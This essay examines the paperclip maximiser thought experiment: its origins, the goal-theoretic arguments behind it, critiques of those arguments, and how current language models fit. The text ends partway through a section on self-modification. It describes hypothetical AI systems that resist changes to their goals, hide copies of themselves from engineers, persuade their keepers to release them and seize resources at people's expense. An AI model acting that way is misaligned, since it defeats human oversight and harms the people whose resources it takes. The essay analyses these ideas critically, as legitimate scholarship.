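# The paperclip maximiser: what the thought experiment assumes about goals, economies and human response

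## The thought experiment and what it assumes

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. The AI eventually turns the Earth, including its people, into paperclips or the machinery for making them. It does this to people because they are made of matter that can become paperclips, and it cares about nothing else. It has not malfunctioned and bears no one ill will.

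Since 2003, writers on the risks of AI have used the thought experiment to argue that a machine could be far cleverer than any human and still pursue something hardly anyone would think worth having. Two people have a claim to have originated it: Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

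### The story in 2003 and in 2014

The usual citation for the thought experiment is Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a six-page conference paper that Bostrom describes as a cartoonish sketch. The paper mentions paperclips twice, for about a sentence each time.

The paperclip example first appears in Bostrom's list of ways in which a superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies, under the point that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He describes one superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to rebel, and another whose sole goal is "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and which would fight any attempt to change that goal. Retellings nearly always drop the first example. The pair shows more clearly than the maximiser alone that a machine's motives could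 be better or worse than ours, and that you can't tell which from its intelligence.

The second passage comes three sections later, among the risks. Bostrom worries that the first superintelligence might lack goodwill towards people in general. Its creators might build it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team of programmers might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system". The mistake could produce an AI whose top goal is to make paperclips, and it would turn the Earth, and later more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom does not mention there what happens to the people. He also does not say what the mistake was, and nobody in the paper asks for paperclips.

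Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the AI a job managing production in a factory, with the final goal of making as many paperclips as it can. The AI converts the Earth into paperclips, and then "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe", as quoted in Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*. This is the version most people know.

The book classifies the story as "infrastructure profusion", Bostrom's name for an AI turning most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal. He distinguishes this from "perverse instantiation", in which an AI fulfils a request in a way nobody foresaw, such as making people smile by manipulating their facial muscles. The AI factory manager is not quite like a genie that twists a wish, because its owners do get paperclips. The problem is how it makes them and that it has no stopping point.

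An obvious fix is to set a target, such as a million paperclips. Bostrom replies in the book that a reasonable AI never assigns zero probability to having failed, so counting the paperclips again always has a slightly higher expected value than halting. Two years earlier, a footnote in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) made the same point about 32 paperclips, on the conditions that the AI loses nothing it values by checking again and has nothing better to do. The book adds exceptions for an AI with a special kind of motivation, or with a goal that penalises very large effects on the world.

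### Who thought of it first

Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed the idea before the paperclip example existed, on the extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of future technology. In March 1999 a member named Billy Brown doubted that a superintelligence would care about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms, and Bostrom (1999) answered, "Why not?" The next year another member, Jon Reeves, asked what motive an AI could have for exterminating several billion people, given the time and energy it would take. Yudkowsky (2000) replied on 7 September that it would have none. The worry, he wrote, was that the AI would see no particular difference between people and other matter, and would use them "for spare parts".

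The earliest known mention of paperclips is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the same list on 11 March 2003. He described the hostile AIs that disturbed him as pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips. He mentioned this in passing, without introducing it as a new idea, and did not describe a planet being turned into factories. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and put it on his website within days.

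That gives Yudkowsky a lead of more than four months, but conference papers take months to appear, and Bostrom may well have written his before March. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice, on other subjects, and credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky believes he was first. In 2023 he offered $200 for an older message in which he remembers setting the idea out properly, but no such message has turned up. Yudkowsky wrote the earliest known dated mention, and Bostrom wrote the earliest known dated story. The dates don't show which of them had the idea first, or whether one got it from the other in conversation.

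### Two readings of the mistake

Bostrom's "big mistake" could be of two quite different kinds, and readers have split accordingly.

On one reading, people gave the AI a misspecified goal, one that doesn't capture what they wanted. The factory's owner wants a profitable business in a world worth living in, but the AI's goal is to make "as many paperclips as possible". *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the book, responds to the common objection that a superintelligence would surely know what the owner meant. It answers that the AI would know, but would still pursue the goal the programmers put in, which is different from the goal of doing what they meant.

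On the other reading, the AI has a mislearned goal, meaning that it picked up a different goal in training from the one its trainers intended. Nobody asks for paperclips. A company tries to train a helpful assistant, but training instead gives it the goal of making as many copies as possible of some tiny molecular shape that happens to look a little like a paperclip. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a community wiki entry by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, reports that Yudkowsky has since said he originally intended this lesson. The entry therefore now calls the AI a "squiggle maximiser", which avoids suggesting that someone asked for paperclips.

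The surviving documents give that recollection little support. The sentence from March 2003 is too brief to favour either reading. The following February, on another mailing list, SL4, Keith Henson suggested that a paperclip-making mind might start to think about what paperclips are for, and move on to report covers or magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004) asked why that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips, and added that anyone who wants something else should not build such a mind. That remark leaves the choice of goal with the builder, which is closer to the misspecified reading. But it is an aside in an argument about something else, and the fuller message that Yudkowsky remembers may be lost.

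The difference matters mostly for the remedy. Choosing a better goal would have prevented the disaster if the goal was misspecified, but not if it was mislearned, since the trainers could have chosen a flawless goal and still got squiggles. Once the AI has the goal, it behaves the same way in both cases.

### The terms

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the maximiser more precisely than Bostrom does, as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It scores outcomes by multiplying the number of paperclips by the seconds each one lasts, over the whole lifetime of the universe. This scoring rule is a utility function, which means it gives every outcome a number, so we can describe the agent as preferring higher numbers. A thousand paperclips that last ten seconds score 10,000, as do ten paperclips that last a thousand seconds. A world full of contented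 people but no paperclips scores zero.

An agent rarely knows what an action will lead to, so it needs a way to compare gambles. It can compare their expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose every paperclip lasts equally long, so only the number matters. One plan is certain to yield 1,000 paperclips, and another has an even chance of yielding 3,000 or none. The second has an expected yield of 0.5 × 3,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 1,500, so the maximiser chooses it, without the unease a cautious factory owner would feel.

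The discount factor measures an agent's patience. It is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value to the agent of a gain next year, relative to the same gain now. With a factor of 0.9, a hundred paperclips next year count for as much as 90 today, and a hundred paperclips ten years away count for about 35. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't discount future paperclips, so his maximiser values a paperclip in a billion years as much as one today, which makes it about as patient as an agent can be.

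A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. Making paperclips is the maximiser's final goal, and getting steel wire is an instrumental one, which it would drop if it could make paperclips more cheaply from sand. Goal preservation is an agent's effort to keep its final goals from being changed. For example, an AI that expects engineers to edit its goal might hide a copy of itself where they will not look.

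Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He excludes the computer Deep Blue because it could only play chess, and large corporations because they are too loosely organised to count as a single intellect and do many things worse than one person would.

Bostrom's 2012 paper named two theses about how intelligence relates to goals and gave them their standard wording. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For instance, a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, so the thesis leaves open whether such a mind would be wise, or rational in some richer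 sense. The word "almost" allows for a few odd exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to share instrumental goals. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The sand-counter and the paperclip maximiser have unrelated final goals, but each would do better with more energy and could do little after being switched off.

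Finally, a singleton is an agent or decision-making body with no effective rival in the world. Examples would be a world government that no country or faction could defy, or a superintelligence that had disarmed everyone else.

### Six assumptions

The catastrophe in the story requires much more than a clever machine and a silly goal, although a quick telling can make those seem enough. Bostrom states some of the other assumptions openly in his 2003 paper and passes over the rest.

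1. The AI has one final goal, and no number of paperclips is enough. Bostrom states this outright, with "sole goal" and "as many paperclips as possible". He does not think that every mind works this way, and remarks that human beings may have no identifiable top goal at all. Oddly, he recommends the single explicit top goal as a safety measure, on the grounds that an AI which starts out with a friendly one will keep it. The design that makes the maximiser so dangerous is the one he wanted for the benevolent machine.

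2. The goal lasts. This too is explicit. The maximiser resists any attempt to alter its goal, and Bostrom argues elsewhere in the paper that an agent would generally be irrational to change its own top goal.

3. Pursuing the goal leads the AI to seek power over everything within reach. Here the paper of 2003 has a gap. Bostrom goes from the goal to the conversion of the Earth in one step, with the words "with the consequence that". He does write that a superintelligence could kill off all other agents or block their interference, but that concerns what it could do, and a reason for doing it is a separate matter. The reason arrives in 2012, with the instrumental convergence thesis.

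4. The AI can do without the human economy. Bostrom never states this. The nearest he comes is a list of technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop quickly, among them molecular manufacturing (building things molecule by molecule) and space probes that copy themselves. A machine with those in hand would have no use for miners or power-station crews. How it lives until then he does not discuss. A magazine-style retelling from September 2014, CSER's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, on the website of a Cambridge research centre for existential risk, has the AI collecting paperclips, then buying and stealing them, before it perhaps turns the whole Earth into a factory. Buying requires sellers, so for much of that version the AI lives off the economy it will later destroy.

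5. The AI gains more by taking what people have than by trading with them. Nothing in the 2003 paper compares the two. Yudkowsky gave a reason in a list of theses that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2016): people contain atoms that could be paperclips, so leaving them alive has an opportunity cost, the paperclips that the AI forgoes. True enough, but a cost settles nothing until somebody sets it against the benefit, and living people might make or supply a great many paperclips. Bostrom's own wording in 2012 is conditional. An AI that wants digits of pi turns on humanity if and when it expects more digits from destroying people than from continuing to cooperate.

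6. Nobody stops it. Bostrom covers this at some length and hedges nearly all of it. The first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be unrivalled and able to thwart any opposition. The step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "may" take days rather than years, which would leave little time to react. Even an AI on an isolated computer "might" talk its keepers into letting it out. By 2012 he was warning that where other powerful agents exist, or may exist, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

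The first two assumptions describe the AI, so a storyteller can stipulate them. The other four are much harder to settle by stipulation because they are largely about the world around the AI: what there is to gain from power, who runs the mines, what people have to offer, and how fast they react.

### Possible and likely

One coherent description is enough to show that something is possible, but a claim that it is likely needs some account of how often the conditions for it come about. For example, a fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, but this happens only about once in a million sets of twenty tosses.

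Bostrom used the story as a counterexample to the belief that high intelligence must bring decent, or at least recognisable, values with it. A single imaginable mind is enough to refute that belief. His paper introduces the maximiser under the heading that artificial minds *need not* have humanlike motives, says that such a machine "seems perfectly possible", and later adds that a programming mistake *could* produce one. Multicore and colleagues explain that paperclips suited the example because nobody was likely to build such an AI and because paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike a cure for cancer or victory in a war. In 2026 the computer scientist Venkat Arun drew the same modest lesson from the story, that intelligence does not guarantee shared values.

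Bostrom notes that even the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is logically possible, and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. In the same paper, he also suggests that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips or calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. If right, this second claim bears on what engineers will probably end up building, but a story cannot establish that it is true.

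By 2014 the claim had grown again. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, gives the central thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe, here the extinction of human civilisation, is a "plausible default outcome" of an explosive rise in machine intelligence, and that such a rise is a serious possibility. The premises include the two theses about goals and a claim that the AI would have the means to bring everything on Earth under its control. The paperclip story illustrates these premises but gives no evidence for them, so finding it absurd does not refute the book. A reader who finds the story coherent still needs a reason to expect anything like it to happen.

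The whole sequence requires all six assumptions to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. But they are not independent. An AI that went from human level to superintelligence in a few days would be hard to stop and might soon have little need of human suppliers, so a fast rise would make the fourth and sixth assumptions more likely, while a slow one would make them less likely. Any such figure would also cover only this catastrophe. An AI with a limited goal, or one that still depended on people, might do a great deal of damage in some other way.

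## What it means to maximise a single goal

In this thought experiment, maximising means making utility as large as possible, and the AI's utility is proportional to the number of paperclips. If n is that number, U(n) = kn for some positive constant k, leaving aside how long each paperclip lasts. The trillionth paperclip adds as much utility as the first, so the AI always gains by making another.

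The maximiser also accepts any risk that raises the expected number of paperclips. Suppose it owns a billion paperclips, and somebody offers a bet that doubles them with probability 0.501 and otherwise destroys them all. The expected number after the bet is 0.501 × 2 billion, or 1.002 billion, so the maximiser accepts, and if it wins it accepts again. Each choice is correct by its own scoring, even though the chance that it has any paperclips left after ten such bets is about one in a thousand.

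### Four agents in one factory

An agent can want paperclips without maximising their number. Its goal can have a cap, so that a million or more paperclips score 1 and any smaller number scores 0. It can accept any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold, an example of what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for "good enough". Or it can have several goals that limit each other, as people do.

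Suppose each of these agents has to choose between two plans for the same factory. Running the factory normally leaves the neighbouring town unharmed and has a 99 per cent chance of yielding a million paperclips. Seizing the town's steel and electricity ruins the town but has a 99.9 per cent chance of yielding 50 million. If either plan fails, it yields no paperclips.

| Agent | How it scores a plan | Run the factory | Seize the town | Choice |
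|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Expected number of paperclips | 990,000 | 49,950,000 | Seize |
| Capped goal | Probability of at least a million | 0.99 | 0.999 | Seize |
| Good enough | Accepts any probability of a million above 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 | Either |
| Two goals | 1 for a million paperclips, plus 1 for an unharmed town | 1.99 | 0.999 | Run |

Surprisingly, the capped agent ruins a town for an extra 0.9 of a percentage point of certainty. The cap limits how many paperclips it wants but not how sure it wants to be of having them, so it still maximises a probability. The good-enough agent may well leave the town alone, particularly if it starts with plans that use few resources and takes the first acceptable one, but its rule doesn't forbid the seizure.

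The agent with two goals spares the town only because the town is one of them. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples would flatten it. Goals restrain each other when each matters less the better it is satisfied. Say an AI has 100 tonnes of steel to divide between paperclips and bridges. If every tonne adds the same utility however much steel has already gone to that use, the AI puts all 100 tonnes into whichever use adds more per tonne, even if the difference is tiny. If the utility of each use is instead the square root of the tonnes it gets, an even split gives √50 + √50, or about 14.1, compared with 10 for putting everything into paperclips.

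Humans mostly seem to want many different things without reducing them to one number. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* argued in 2014 that any sensibly designed mind would do the same, because the reduction takes a lot of work and people rarely bother. Another replied that human minds are messy products of natural selection, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could simply give it a single utility function. The reply may be right about what a designer could do, but it assumes that somebody writes the mind by hand.

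### The millionth paperclip and the next recount

Bostrom's reply to the cap is that the AI can never be certain it has succeeded. This assumes a "sensible Bayesian agent", one that assigns probabilities to its beliefs and revises them as evidence comes in. In a 2014 essay for IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, the philosopher John Danaher recounts how Bostrom goes on to imagine the AI building an enormous computer to look for some obscure way it might have failed.

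Suppose the AI has made what looks like a million paperclips and puts the chance that it has fallen short at 0.001, so its expected utility is 0.999. Each recount halves that chance, because the AI makes up any shortfall it finds, but it also reduces the AI's utility by 0.0001.

| Recount | Doubt afterwards | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | +0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | +0.00015 |
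| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | +0.000025 |
| 4 | 0.0000625 | 0.0000625 | −0.0000375 |

If recounts use no resources, the AI never stops, because every entry in the gain column is above zero, however long the table gets. All the recounts together can never add more than 0.001, but an agent with no other goal will pursue any gain at all. If the resources they use are included, the AI stops after three recounts.

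Even a small loss of utility per recount is enough to stop the AI. If that loss is cut a millionfold, to 0.0000000001, the AI still stops after 23 recounts. So the argument needs resource use to reduce the AI's utility by nothing, or by so little that it can go on checking until it has done a great deal of damage. Turning a mountain range into counting machines takes vast amounts of steel and energy, but an AI whose utility function mentions only the million paperclips loses no utility by using them.

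An AI could have several reasons to stop turning steel into paperclips. It might care about another use for the steel, or its goal might have a deadline. If the goal is a million paperclips by six o'clock this evening, nothing the AI does after six can change its score. *Superintelligence 12* suggests short time horizons for this reason, along with aversion to risk and goals that take few resources to fulfil, since all of these give an AI less reason to build huge infrastructure.

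Other people could also give the AI a reason to stop recounting. Suppose the fourth recount needs the town's power supply, and there is one chance in 10,000 that the townspeople respond by wrecking the warehouse for good. If the AI's goal is for the paperclips to exist, and not merely to have been made, that risk lowers its chance of success by about 0.0001, which is more than the recount would add. This holds only while the townspeople can still get at the warehouse.

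Danaher also considers telling the AI to stop once it is 95 per cent sure that it has met its goal, which would remove the reason for endless recounting. Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees the AI will reach 95 per cent in a way people would find natural. The good-enough agent in the factory has the same problem. This worry is weaker than the original one, because a destructive plan remains available but the AI has no reason to prefer it. Danaher does not know what to make of the exchange. Far-fetched possibilities might become likely once a superintelligence exists, and it is hard to say what standard to hold them to.

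### Whether capable agents have to maximise

If tamer designs are possible, builders could choose one, but according to a well-known argument the choice would not last, because any sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it maximised expected utility. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, put forward an early version of the argument in 2007 and 2008, and Yudkowsky developed it.

Suppose an AI has zinc wire but prefers steel to zinc, copper to steel, and zinc to copper. A trader offers it steel for the zinc plus a penny, then copper for the steel plus a penny, then zinc for the copper plus a penny. The AI accepts each offer and ends up with its original zinc, three pennies poorer, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. The argument is that a capable agent would not let people exploit it this way, so its preferences must have whatever structure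 prevents this.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already proved a theorem about that structure in the 1940s. An agent's choices fit the expected-utility rule if and only if its preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
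- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is good enough to beat B, and another is bad enough to lose to it.

The zinc-trader breaks transitivity, but the conclusion requires showing that breaking any of the four axioms leaves an agent open to loss. The fullest attempt is Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which offers an argument of this general kind for each axiom.

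In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) objects that no theorem establishes what people in AI safety have said coherence theorems establish. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result doesn't mention exploitation. The "complete class theorem", also often cited, does concern strategies that leave an agent worse off, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it, but a person could easily still be torn even with the dollar added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and no utility function captures the preferences of an agent with such a gap.

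There is a money pump for this case too. The person has the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album because they prefer neither, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, which leaves them a dollar worse off. But nothing forces them to make the second swap. They can follow a policy of never choosing anything they like less than something they have already turned down. Since they turned down the egg with the dollar, they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. The policy never makes them act against a preference, and Thornley argues that it protects them against every money pump of this type, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, makes the general claim precise and proves it false.

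So an AI that cared about both paperclips and forests could treat the two as partly incomparable without anyone being able to take all its resources through a series of trades. In the comments on Thornley's post, a critic complained that Thornley was attacking loose English summaries of theorems whose assumptions everyone knew about. They disagreed over whether anyone had made an error, but agreed that the theorems alone can't show that an AI will be dangerous, because somebody must first argue that it will have goals.

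Adam Bales (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to model how an AI behaves. He objects instead to the money pump for continuity. Suppose an AI prefers a modest but safe outcome to any gamble with even the slightest chance of catastrophe. It will pay a penny to avoid that risk, whether it is 10 per cent or one in a trillion. This may be odd, but a trader can't exploit it to guarantee the AI a loss.

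Bales also doubts that a capable AI would bother to make itself unexploitable. Company boards decide by majority vote, and majority preferences can be cyclic, like the zinc-trader's. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies keep their boards despite fierce competition, presumably because hardly anyone is able to exploit the cycle. Consistent preferences also would not protect an AI from fraud or force, and obeying the axioms exactly, over a detailed picture of the world, would take an impossible amount of computing. He still thinks a mild pressure pushes AI systems closer to expected-utility maximisation than they would otherwise be, mostly in situations they often encounter.

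Even if the argument worked, it would not show that an AI would be a paperclip maximiser. Bales points out that any behaviour counts as maximising some utility function. An AI that only hums, for example, maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it hums and 0 to the rest. In the factory example, the capped agent and the agent with two goals both maximise expected utility. The axioms constrain how an agent's preferences fit together, but not what it wants or how much of it would be enough. Someone who expects an AI to have one unlimited goal needs a reason to expect that goal in particular.

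### Whether something so clever could want something so trivial

Many people find the goal the hardest part of the thought experiment to accept, because they expect a machine that understands physics, politics and literature to notice that paperclips don't matter. Multicore and colleagues concede that the maximiser can look more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence, but answer that it looks stupid only by the standard of human goals.

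In 2021 Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reduced the case for existential risk from AI to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. They argued that each premise is plausible, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which matches or exceeds human ability in every relevant respect, including the ability to think about ethics and about which goals are worth having. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving whatever goals one has. On this view, an AI with enough general intelligence to outwit humanity would also be able to see what is wrong with turning people into paperclips.

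Müller and Cannon consider an AI whose only goal is to win at Go. Writers on AI risk readily suppose that it will work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone might improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also work out that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. It seems arbitrary to assume that it would reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

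In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any mental ability, including ethical reasoning, that would not serve some goal. For example, a maximiser trying to fool a moral philosopher would need to be good at moral philosophy.

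In the Go example, he distinguishes between considering a thought and concluding that it is true. The machine can consider whether killing everyone is bad. It can also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but more intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that it is. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same, so the machine is right to reject the claim that it is. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can see that the claim is true and still have no reason to care.

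The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximiser couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal. Häggström answered that an AI that would change its goal on finding a worthier one was never a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal was something like "make paperclips until something better turns up". This answer relies partly on how he defines the maximiser, and Häggström later admits that it is somewhat circular. It assumes that a very intelligent mind could have a fixed final goal about paperclips, which is close to what Müller and Cannon deny.

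Häggström thinks the best hope of a maximiser giving up paperclips is what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them is moved to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that they are all true but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. If they were all true, the maximiser would abandon its goal, but people might still not survive. If the moral truth were that only pleasure matters, a fully moral superintelligence might replace human beings with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

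Some views fall between the claim that a superintelligence could have any goal and the claim that it could only follow the true morality. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea that a superintelligence's goals might drift over time towards one of a limited number of stable sets of goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a similar pressure that doesn't involve ethics. An AI might rewrite its own utility function to become a better bargainer, and in a very competitive environment many AIs might end up with almost the same one. If so, a superintelligence's goals would depend on its intelligence, though they might be no better for people.

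Häggström has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether the maximiser is coherent. Müller and Cannon can show a contradiction only if knowing about ethics motivates an agent to act on it, which is a large assumption. Their objection is stronger against the claim that a real AI's goals will be unrelated to how it became intelligent. Häggström doesn't make that claim, and whether it is true depends on how people build the AI.

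### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by predicting human writing. Salib and Goldstein (2025) point out in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that the classic arguments for AI risk predate these systems and fit them poorly. Those arguments often go beyond the modest orthogonality thesis and treat an AI's goal as if it were drawn at random from all possible goals, most of which leave no room for people. But a system that becomes capable by imitating people picks up roughly human goals from the same text it learns to reason from.

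Salib and Goldstein add that, on the classic view, better reasoning should bring more maximising. They saw no sign that language models, which had become excellent reasoners by 2025, were maximisers of any kind. They find it hard to imagine Claude or GPT-5 counting and recounting a user's paperclips while consuming the world.

This is good evidence against the random draw. It is weaker evidence about maximising, because what people find hard to imagine a chatbot doing is a poor guide to how an agent with long-running tasks and large resources would behave. Measured behaviour is a better guide, and researchers have since collected some. The recounting story concerns an AI for which using more resources has no downside, and no chatbot has been in that position.

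Salib and Goldstein are optimistic because language models learn by imitating human text, which may make them humanlike. But they warn that a second phase of training might push models back towards the strange goals of the older arguments. In this phase, developers reward long chains of reasoning that end in correct answers to checkable problems, for instance in mathematics. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go and played in ways that experts found alien. Training that maximises a score need not produce a system that wants to maximise that score or anything else, but it does loosen the tie to human text. Salib and Goldstein also think that humanlike AIs could be dangerous because, like humans, they would compete with people for scarce resources.

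### Simple goals in complicated minds

In *A simple case for extreme inner misalignment* (July 2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a reason to expect extreme goals even from systems that nobody designed to have them. The essay reconstructs Yudkowsky's thinking about mislearned goals, and Ngo does not claim to endorse the argument.

The argument has two premises. The first is that becoming more intelligent requires compressing one's representations of the world into fewer, more general ideas. Newton's laws, for example, cover both falling stones and orbiting planets, which had once needed separate explanations. If a mind builds its goals out of the same representations as its beliefs, its goals will get simpler too. The second premise is that the simplest goals score the world by adding up many small, similar pieces over a very wide stretch of space and time. "As many molecular squiggles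 as possible, everywhere and for ever" is such a goal, unlike "a good life for my family, within the law, without upsetting the neighbours". Together, the premises suggest that a mind could begin with a jumble of half-human goals and move towards something like the paperclip maximiser as it grows more capable.

This argument gives a reason to expect a particular kind of utility function, which the exploitation argument did not. But its step from beliefs to goals is doubtful. Beliefs compress well because the world has regularities, and a physicist who replaces twenty rules with one usually predicts better. An agent that replaces twenty goals with one probably achieves less, judged by the original twenty. People also don't generally stop caring about their friends when they come to understand the world through a few deep principles.

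How simple a goal is also depends on which ideas a mind already has. An AI that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing has a detailed idea of what people want, so "do what these people want" may be as simple for it as any goal about squiggles.

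## Whether the AI would keep its goal

In the thought experiment, an AI that wants only paperclips still wants only paperclips after it has rewritten most of its own software and learned far more about the world than its builders knew. This assumes three separate things: that the AI would want to keep its goal, that it would manage to keep it through repeated redesign, and that training gave it a stable goal to begin with. Most of the literature is about the first, and even a good argument for it would not establish the other two.

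### The argument from the present goal

Bostrom gave the argument in 2003 and called it elementary. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. At any moment, an agent judges its options by the goal it has at that moment.
2. If an agent that wants X turned itself into one that wants Y, X would become less likely.
3. So an agent that wants X will not rationally turn itself into one that wants Y.

Suppose the maximiser could make a billion paperclips over its lifetime, but a small edit to its code would make it want staples instead. After the edit, it would make a billion staples and not regret the change. But it must decide before the edit, when it values only paperclips, so it would have reason to refuse a future with none. Bostrom compares this to friendship, arguing that someone who sets out to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend now.

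The AI protects its goal because more paperclips are likely to be made if it keeps pursuing them, so the argument doesn't require any special attachment to the goal. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom adds that the argument covers only final goals, since a sensible agent constantly changes its instrumental goals as it learns. He also suggests that keeping its final goal matters more to such an agent than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to mind the deletion of one copy if something else will continue to pursue paperclips.

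Bostrom limits the argument to a mind with a clearly identified top goal, which humans may lack. In his later example of a human changing goals, a person who doesn't much like children decides to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. This person may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent and accept the change as part of it. Either way, people sometimes knowingly accept a change in their final goals.

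The second premise also requires the agent to predict what an edit to its goal would do. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, states that the agent must both care only about maximising its utility function and be intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, considered the case where nobody knows what the agent wants, using decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rationality still biases them towards preserving those desires, but does not guarantee that they will.

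Steve Omohundro argued for a more ambitious version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He wrote that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, and that one of these is to protect their utility function. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk summarising the argument, is an AI that loves books until an arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them, after which it would work against everything it used to care about.

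Omohundro thinks an AI would be eager to modify itself, because a better algorithm would benefit it for the whole of its future. A mistake that altered its goal would do damage for just as long. He therefore expects the AI to study itself closely before changing anything, and to write out its goal explicitly, even if its builders had left that goal implicit in an algorithm. This claim goes well beyond Bostrom's. If Omohundro is right, an AI with muddled goals would turn itself into one with a definite goal, and Bostrom's argument would then apply to it. But this step relies on the exploitation argument, which Thornley and Bales dispute. An AI could protect what it cares about without reducing it to a single number.

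### Three ways to judge the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised the argument mathematically and looked for cases where it fails. In one of their models, the agent acts in the world at each step and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any function. Each step receives a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ shrinks the scores of later steps.

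The agent can add up those scores in different ways. Write u₁ for its present utility function, u₂ for the one it will have at the next step, and so on, and write h₁, h₂, h₃ for everything that has happened by the end of each step. A "hedonistic" agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then:

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

A "realistic" agent scores every step with the function it has now, and correctly predicts how its altered self would behave:

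u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

An "ignorant" agent uses the same formula with its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if modifying itself would not change its behaviour.

Take an AI that expects to make a million paperclips a year for the next ten years. It finds a way to rewrite its goal so that every year scores as well as five million paperclips would, whatever happens. After the rewrite it would make none. Ignoring discounting, the three agents see the choice like this:

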